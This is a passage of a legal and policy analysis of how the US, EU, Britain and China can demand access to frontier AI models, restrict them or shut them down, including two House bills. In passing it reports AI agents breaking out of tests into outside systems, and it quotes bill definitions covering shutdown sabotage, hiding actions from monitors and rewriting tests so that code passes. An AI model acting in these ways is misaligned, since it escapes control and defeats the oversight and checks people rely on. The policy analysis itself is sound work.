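VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a "secret regulatory regime". He still thinks the NSA's handling of the encryption problem looks smart. If he is right about the models, the voluntary review created in June has been stricter in practice than the White House has admitted.

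### Which laws could support an order

If a lab refused a request to stop, officials would have to find a law that let them compel it. No statute gives the NSA general power over private research, and the existing secrecy laws are poorly suited to this.

#### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventors who have never worked for it. When someone applies for a patent, the patent office can show the application to defense agencies. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. Several thousand orders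 are in force.

The NSA has used the act against cryptographers. In 1978 it obtained an order covering a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a couple of months.

But the act applies only to inventions in patent applications. Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to file one for a weakness in a mathematical problem, and patent law does not cover abstract mathematics. The act therefore does not apply to a lab that keeps its discovery as a trade secret or publishes it.

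#### Classified information and nuclear secrets

Ordinary classification rules do not easily apply to private research. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A federal law makes it a crime to publish secrets about codes and code-breaking, but only if the government has classified them.

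Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design "Restricted Data" as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person is a physicist working alone with no government contract. The attorney general can ask a court to stop its disclosure. Mark and Scher present the act as the natural precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. Congress would have to pass a similar law for cryptography, since this one covers only nuclear matters.

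The NSA's proposals could get around this without a new statute. If a lab's code-breaking team works closely with the NSA, the government can argue that the team's results are partly its own and classify them. People who get a security clearance sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, and those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit their writing for review before publishing it. The Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), against a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. A researcher who accepts a clearance to keep doing mathematics would therefore agree by contract to much of the control that Congress has never granted the government.

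#### The First Amendment

An order against publishing would also be a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. Courts are more hostile to such restraints than to almost any other limit on speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme for classifying AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional for the same reason. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

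The government has met the test for blocking publication once, at least for a while. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers case partly because Congress had authorized injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act, and he worried that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. Six months later other people had published much the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

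In *Bernstein v. United States*, which concerned cryptography itself, the courts ruled the other way. In the 1990s, export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court held that his source code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The panel objected that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no review by a judge. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final ruling followed. Mark and Scher add that the reasoning covers software used in academic research, and that courts may protect commercial research less.

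The outcome would depend largely on what Anthropic or OpenAI wanted to publish. A working method for breaking a common form of encryption might well pass the test, because criminals could use it the same day and nobody could take it back. A proof that a problem is easier than expected probably would not, especially as the companies see no immediate threat. The government would also have to explain why withholding a result in San Francisco helps if a lab in Hangzhou is three months behind.

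If officials ordered companies not to do the research at all, the government could argue that running a model on a hard problem is conduct, like running a chemical reactor, and that the First Amendment protects only the resulting paper. The companies would answer that a ban on research also prevents them from publishing what they would have found. Courts have never settled how far the Constitution protects research itself, and the government might have a better chance of defending this order than a ban on publication. It would still need a statute authorizing the order, and nobody has identified one.

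### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA has asked cryptographers for restraint before. University researchers began publishing serious work on encryption in the 1970s, and the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, worried that foreign governments would learn from it. The American Council on Education set up a study group of academics with an NSA representative. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but the author would make the final decision. Davida, who invented the cipher device, dissented because he thought the review was unnecessary and harmful.

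Some researchers sent in papers and others ignored the system, which gradually fell out of use as the field grew. Academic cryptographers later developed much of the encryption that now protects the internet. That is decent evidence against Inman's fears, although it can't show what foreign governments learned in the meantime.

Inman's request also came with some pressure. In 1982, by then the CIA's deputy director, he warned scientists that if they didn't agree to voluntary limits, legislators would probably impose stricter ones. But he was predicting that Congress might act after a public debate, while Michael was talking about powers the executive branch could use by itself within hours.

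The 1981 system had public terms and applied to finished papers, while the reported 2026 request was secret and stopped the research. The request was also much easier to carry out. Inman had to persuade hundreds of professors, most of whom had tenure and could work with only a pencil and perhaps a university computer. In 2026 the NSA could stop much of the most advanced work by talking to three companies, each of which needed the government's goodwill for other reasons.

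### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court has long recognized that officials can censor without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that the police had the lists. Although the commission had no power to ban books, the Court held the practice unconstitutional because distributors do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" from public officers.

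*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the NRA, after a school shooting she urged insurers to stop doing business with the group, and told one insurer that she would go easy on its unrelated violations if it did. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the NRA had a valid claim if it could prove this. Officials may criticize and persuade as forcefully as they like, as long as they do nothing that a listener, considering the whole context, would reasonably take as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

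Nearly all of these count against Michael's remark. He named a punishment the government had recently used, and he spoke as a leader of the body asking for cooperation. But *Vullo* concerns expression, so a developer would have a weaker case if he pressed it to hand over a model than if he pressed it to keep a paper secret.

The NSA's request is harder to classify. Nobody has reported a threat, and the agency does not regulate AI companies. It could argue that it explained a danger to people who understood it better than anyone, and that they agreed to wait. But Clayton, who oversees the NSA, also chairs the Force, whose vice chair has promised export controls for those who do not cooperate. Anthropic had faced both a blacklisting and an export ban that year. A judge told to consider the whole context could hardly ignore these facts, but would probably still want some evidence that the NSA,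 or someone speaking for it, relied on those powers.

That evidence would be hard to get, because the people who have it are unlikely to sue. A lab that sued would have to reveal sensitive findings and fight an agency it works with every week. An academic who loses access to a model has more reason to sue, and the NRA also sued over pressure on someone else. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court turned away people who claimed that federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts. The companies had their own reasons to moderate content, and the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the removals. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic likewise published their own reasons for keeping their models away from code-breaking.

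## Access powers written into law in the European Union, Britain and China

For much of 2026, American developers had to guess whether a law backed an official's request. In the European Union, developers can look up the legal article that authorizes one. Britain and China also have statutes that let officials demand help from technology companies, although neither country wrote its main one with frontier models in mind. Clearer law only partly spreads power more widely in these three systems, because a legislature can explicitly give a handful of officials enormous power.

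### The EU's power to inspect a model

The AI Act of 2024 applies directly in all 27 EU countries. It covers "general-purpose AI models", which include every frontier model on sale there. All developers of these models must keep technical documents and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, classed as having "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

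The Commission would normally start with a request under Article 91, which lets it ask for the documents the act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the documents are not enough, *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office may do so to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. For example, if a developer says its safeguards stop a model from helping hackers but its test reports are thin, the Commission could demand access to the model and run its own attacks on it. The office must first consult a board of member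 states' representatives, but it does not need the board's consent or a judge's.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, says access to a model may include its weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is sensible for a test, because a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass, but it also leaves the developer without its own record of what officials did with the model.

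The act limits how officials may use what they obtain. Article 78 requires them to request only data that is strictly necessary and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Nothing in Article 92 lets the Commission use a model to draft policy or gather intelligence.

#### Recalls, fines and the courts

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The text sets a looser test for withdrawal and recall than for reducing a systemic risk, although withdrawal and recall are harsher measures. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition, so on its face the Commission needs only to find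 the measure "necessary and appropriate". A court might well insist on similar evidence for both.

A developer that deliberately or negligently refuses access, ignores a measure or breaks the act's other rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its response before fining it. The July regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer and the right to see the documents behind the findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It can also review every other Commission decision under the act, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. But a lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wants to keep selling a recalled model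 has to ask the court to suspend the recall.

The Commission can move faster in an emergency. The July regulation lets it keep a model off the market, with no set end date, on a preliminary finding of an infringement and before it opens proceedings for a fine. Under the act, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but in urgent cases the hearing comes afterward. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself this power, since the act's own articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. That argument seems respectable, though the Commission would answer that a power to restrict a model includes a power to do it temporarily.

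The AI Act does not address the question that divided Hegseth and Anthropic, because it excludes military, defense and national security uses and leaves these to the member states. If the French defense ministry demanded a French developer's model without its usage policy, the act would neither authorize nor forbid the demand, and the outcome would depend on French law.

#### The first four months of enforcement

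The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have another year to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. At first, the office sent them mainly to companies that were not already talking to it informally.

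On September 11, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" that developers got their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

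The cases may depend on the act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say the Commission therefore has no power over a model that escapes from a test, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Commission can reply that, under the act, developers of systemic-risk models are expected to test them before release, which would make little sense if the act covered nothing that happened before release. A written law has gaps too, but both sides can cite its text and a court can choose between their readings.

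By late November, the Commission had apparently not used its power to demand a model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. He also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines, which suggests that none of these had happened. The AI Office says it prefers to begin with technical discussions. It also has few staff for the work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the office's safety unit at just over 40 people. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

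EU officials gained access to frontier models by agreement. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), they had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company consented in June. By September 10, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic knew in June that the Commission would soon be able to demand access, so the law may have influenced its consent, much as Lutnick's letter may have influenced OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6. But Anthropic could at least read in advance what the Commission could demand and what the consequences of refusing would be.

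Even clear European law cannot guarantee access to an American model. If the US export controls of June had still been in force in August, Anthropic would have needed an American license to show Mythos 5 to EU officials, and would have risked an EU fine for refusing them access. It could have argued that the failure was neither intentional nor negligent, but the Commission would still not have had access to the model.

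### Britain's technical capability notices

Britain has a much older kind of power, built for surveillance. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a secretary of state, usually the home secretary, can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice. This orders the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations, which can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The police or an intelligence agency still need a separate warrant or authorization to obtain anyone's messages, and the company must be able to comply with it.

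The minister must consult the company and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, must then approve it. The commissioner applies the standards of judicial review, so the test is whether the minister's conclusion was lawful and reasonable, even if the commissioner would have decided otherwise. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can take the matter to the head of the oversight body. A company can ask the minister to reconsider a notice, and the minister must then consult a commissioner and a technical advisory board. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval.

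That is more independent scrutiny than any American official needed in 2026. The weakness is secrecy, since the company needs the minister's permission to reveal that a notice exists. The government says criminals who learn which services the police can read will switch to others.

#### The order to Apple

In early 2025, news organizations reported that Britain had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read customers' iCloud data. The order targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on customers' own devices, so that Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Britain wanted a standing ability to read accounts it had not yet named, whereas the FBI had wanted help with particular suspects' phones.

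Apple challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret. The judges refused to hide its existence, the names of the parties or the subject of the claim, as Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recount in a later judgment. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own challenge in March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

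American officials had more immediate effect than the judges did. The reported order could have exposed Americans' data, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about from China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported that October that Britain had issued a new notice covering only British users. The British minister appears to have given way to an ally's objections despite having a clear statute and a judge's approval.

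The tribunal heard the dispute over secrecy partly in public, partly without the campaign groups, and partly without either the groups or Apple. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued for those excluded. On November 19, 2026, the three judges confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" and found no proof that saying so would harm national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges thought anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew.

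The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and its contents are still secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the original order.

#### Whether a notice could reach an AI developer

The act does not mention AI models, but its definitions seem to cover a company that runs a chatbot and stores its customers' conversations. A telecommunications operator is anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in Britain. Such services include helping customers create, manage or store communications, and a communication can be between a person and a thing.

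If that reading is right, a minister could order an AI developer to keep the ability to hand over a suspect's chats. A developer would be in Apple's position if it planned to encrypt customers' conversations so that its own staff could not read them. More speculatively, the power might also extend to an AI agent that works on a customer's computer, since the act also covers warrants for hacking devices.

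A notice has to serve surveillance that the act authorizes, so a minister could not easily use one to make a developer hand over a model's weights, drop a usage policy or supply the armed forces. Nobody outside the government and the company would know if an AI developer had already received a notice.

#### The AI Security Institute's agreements

Britain relies on developers' consent to test frontier models. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access under agreements, often before release, and get expert testing and some goodwill in return.

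The arrangement can give the institute closer access than an ordinary customer gets. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading American models. The two bodies ran the American models with some safeguards disabled to measure the models' full capabilities, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They probably needed the developers' help to do that.

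But an agreement lasts only as long as the developer is willing and able to honor it. The institute was evaluating Anthropic's models in June when the American export controls cut off its access. A statutory right to inspect would not have restored that access, for the same reason that the EU's would not. Such a right would help more against a developer that preferred not to be tested, but the institute would then need rules on what the power may be used for and how developers can appeal, which it can do without today.

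### China's duties to assist

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence services ask for necessary help. Neither article defines "necessary" help, requires a judge's approval or sets a time limit. Anyone who obstructs the work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

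Scholars and companies have argued for years about how much the law compels companies to do. In 2018 Huawei, the telecommunications company, gave US regulators an opinion from Chinese lawyers that the law did not let the state force equipment makers to plant back doors. On this view, the phrase "in accordance with law" means that officials must find any specific power in another statute, and Article 8 also requires them to respect people's rights. Critics answer that a Chinese company could hardly refuse an intelligence service and expect a court to take its side. The critics seem closer to right about what happens in practice, since judges in China answer to the same Communist Party as the intelligence services.

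Article 14 is broad enough that it could plausibly cover a request for a model's weights or for a version without refusals, though its text mentions neither AI nor software. No published order shows the services using it this way, but a company that received such an order would have to keep it secret.

#### The regulators and generative AI

The public can see more of what China's civilian regulators do. Interim rules that took effect in August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. A service that can influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and the company must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, which is both a government regulator and an office of the Communist Party. During an inspection, the company must explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and provide any necessary technical and data support.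 Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model but does not offer it to anyone in the country.

There is good evidence that officials use these powers. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024. That year, the Financial Times reported that the agency's officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with large batches of questions, partly to see how they handled politically sensitive subjects. China therefore has a working system for reviewing models before release, which the White House says it has not created. The Chinese system is meant for censorship as well as safety, and developers that want to reach Chinese customers cannot treat it as voluntary.

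The rules do not specify whether inspectors may take a copy of the weights, but "technical support" could be read to include this.

#### Controls on exporting models

China's Export Control Law of 2020 has similarities to the American system. Officials normally work from a list of controlled items. They can also temporarily control an unlisted item if the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves, but they must announce the control and initially limit it to two years at most. Before it expires, they must reassess it and decide whether to lift it, extend it or add the item to the list. By contrast, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had no end date and no published announcement.

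Officials can also use the Chinese law less visibly, by notifying an exporter that exporting an unlisted technology might endanger national security. The exporter must then apply for a license. This is close to an "is informed" letter. A company that is refused a license can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final, so the law blocks court challenges even more firmly than the American statute does.

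In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added technology for personalized recommendations to a separate catalogue of restricted exports. This gave Beijing a say in any deal that included the app's algorithm. China also added an entry for interactive AI interfaces. Officials could try to apply this entry to a chatbot because it mentions technology for understanding users, but its wording fits speech products better than a frontier model's weights.

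In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, complied with the rules on exporting technology. The announcement shows the government's interest in keeping AI businesses and their technology, but not that it controls the release of models. Chinese developers still planned to give weights away that summer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and scheduled publication of its full weights for July 27. Officials may have been content with that release, or may have had an undisclosed say in it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on open models are more politically exposed than they commonly assume, and the notice provision is one way Beijing could cut off the next open model.

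### Purpose, approval, publicity and appeal

| | EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | British technical capability notice | Chinese National Intelligence Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checking compliance and reducing systemic risk | Keeping a company able to help with authorized surveillance | "National intelligence work", broadly defined |
| Approval | The Commission decides; for an evaluation, the AI Office first consults member states | A minister decides and a judicial commissioner approves | Articles 7 and 14 require none from outside the intelligence services |
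| Publicity | Public rules; the Commission has announced requests but not published them in full | The company may not reveal the notice | The company must keep the work secret |
| Appeal | EU courts, with full power to change a fine | The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, partly in secret | Complaints to the authorities; no specific route to a court |

Of the three, the EU defines the purpose of its access power most clearly, which gives companies grounds to challenge a demand. If the Commission asked for a model in order to help a European competitor, the developer could argue in court that the act does not allow this. A Chinese developer would have a much weaker argument, because almost anything an intelligence officer wants is arguably intelligence work. But the EU still lets one institution investigate a developer, demand its model, judge the results and set the fine. Requiring a board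 or a judge to approve demands for weights would spread that power more widely, though it would slow the process.

In Britain a judicial commissioner must approve a notice, a step the EU lacks, but the commissioner hears mainly from the government and decides in private. Apple's case suggests that publicity brought the notice more scrutiny than approval had. After newspapers reported it, customers learned why they had lost a feature, campaigners could sue and American officials could object. A notice to a small AI developer might never become public, and the developer would have no foreign government to object on its behalf.

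An appeal protects a developer best when it is heard before the harm occurs. The Court of Justice can order a fine repaid in full, but neither it nor the British tribunal can undo what officials learned from a model or an account while the case was pending. Because the Commission can ban a model on a preliminary finding, a developer could also lose sales before a court rules. A developer facing such a ban would want a judge who could hear the case within days, which Anthropic did not have in June.

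## Bills in Congress that would set rules for access and shutdown

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, 2026, he kept the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" or if the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for reimposing them. On August 3, a group of senators asked the administration what standard it uses to restrict a model, which laws it relies on, which agencies decide, and how a company can challenge the decision.

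Congress could answer those questions itself. Two House bills from late July would create emergency powers over frontier models and specify how officials must use them.

### Two versions of an emergency power

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model before it causes harm. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would let the homeland security secretary act after an incident.

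| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The commerce secretary, after consulting an under secretary for AI security | The homeland security secretary, through the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Required finding | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred |
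| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Those that took more than $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Duration | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | No end date |
| Disclosure | Final orders are public, with redactions; Congress gets every order within three days | A report to Congress, with no deadline; the developer notifies users where practicable |
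| Appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department; a court only after a final order | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours; the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Limits on the government's own use | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day and 10 years in prison | $20 million a day |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping someone build a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. To meet this demanding test in June, officials would have had to explain how a bypass that revealed a few minor software flaws could lead to harm on that scale.

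The act would probably weaken Anthropic's best argument from June, that other public models could find the same flaws. Officials would have to disregard information that people can get elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. Another clause counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", so a developer could still argue that the help was publicly available.

The secretary makes the decision alone. He must consult the under secretary, but he appoints that official and does not need the official's agreement. Before making the full finding, he must also prepare a technical assessment using whatever methods he has published, but he can skip the assessment if he has published none.

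A developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order. If the secretary thinks the danger leaves no time for that, he must explain why in writing. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing. The department must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the secretary can choose the hearing officer.

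Under the act, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the June episode could have ended before any judge could consider it. Courts could still hear claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether this exception covers a claim that a secretary used the power to punish a company for its speech, which is one of the claims Anthropic won in California.

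Developers get better protection once the order is final. The secretary must publish his reasons and state what would end the order. He must make a new finding every 90 days to renew it, but he can renew it indefinitely. A federal trial court in Washington must set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit, and it can overturn an order only if it finds it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

An order could be limited to "particular persons or categories of persons", making it much narrower than June's worldwide shutdown. But a secretary could also use this provision to keep a list of approved customers, as Lutnick briefly did, and the emergency provisions do not require similar developers or customers to be treated alike. A secretary could even bar everyone except federal agencies from using a model. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so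 the act would do little to restrain how agencies use a model.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered incident includes a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from its monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have qualified, because the model was doing what its users wanted.

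The definition also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a coding assistant that rewrites a test so that its broken program passes. The secretary's response must be proportionate, so he could hardly shut down a model over that, but the phrase gives officials a lot of discretion.

The definition may be too narrow in another respect, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the best-known incident of the summer might fall outside the act unless a court decided that the test ended when the agents got out. The EU's AI Act raises a similar question.

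If a developer petitions the secretary and the secretary doesn't respond within five days, the petition fails. The order stays in force meanwhile, but the developer can apparently go to the D.C. Circuit immediately, which is faster than under the FRONTIER Act.

A developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights, and officials must verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or "other forensic review". The act gives the government no right to use the model for its own work. It also does not limit what officials may do with anything they learn during a review.

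### The Great American AI Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment on June 4. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrides state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability motivated her to join him.

The draft is largely about supervising developers. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) lists reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties among the draft's main provisions. Spencer Fane reports that it would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, in statute and have the commerce secretary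 appoint its director. A statute would make the unit harder to abolish, but a director who depends on the secretary for the job might still withhold its results.

Spencer Fane's summary of the draft mentions no emergency power over models. The sponsors' FRONTIER Act sets out in detail who may stop a model, what finding is required and how the decision can be appealed. The bill puts one part of the draft into legislative form, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

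The FRONTIER Act would also replace some of the requests that officials now make without a statute, such as the Super Intelligence Force's demand for prompt notice of accidents. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control of the model. The penalty would be up to $1 million a day. The largest developers would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the government, which would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk.

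The House Democratic Commission on AI thought the June draft did not go far enough, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). By early December the full draft was apparently still a draft, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act appears to have become law. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

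### The defense bill for 2027

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, which makes it the most likely vehicle for rules on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version, *S. 4784* (2026), on June 15. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* attributes the senators' interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, citing Hegseth's January memorandum on "any lawful use" and his actions against Anthropic. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), two weeks earlier.

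Field (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, sees the House and Senate defense bills partly as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The reforms she lists include supply chain risk frameworks, which could narrow or expand the grounds for blacklisting an AI company, depending on how they define a risk.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the 2027 defense authorization bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on December 8. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the chambers, so the main bargaining was probably over, though Congress still had to vote on the new text.

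Representative Sam Liccardo had tried to protect suppliers more directly. His amendment to the Defense Production Act would have barred agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy a high-risk product, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. The committee rejected it. One member objected that Congress had not yet decided what to do about AI and should not try to settle the matter in an amendment. The procedural objection is fair, but Congress extended the act in September without settling the question.

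### Amodei's proposal for outside testing

On June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a federal power to block dangerous models. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval. Under his proposal, an outside tester would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could stop or reverse the release. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

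Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that sets out several ways to provide that protection. In one version, an agency would have to ask a court to block a model, and it could sue only over specific failures, such as the developer not publishing its test results, the tester having too little access, or the tester finding a significant risk of catastrophe. In an emergency the agency could act first, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold models of equal ability to the same standard.

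These safeguards are much stronger than those in the FRONTIER Act. Under them, a secretary could not have acted on his own reading of Amazon's findings, and he would have had to explain why he restricted Fable 5 but not similar models. The framework also starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and warns that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so over time it could fail to cover strong models that developers trained efficiently.

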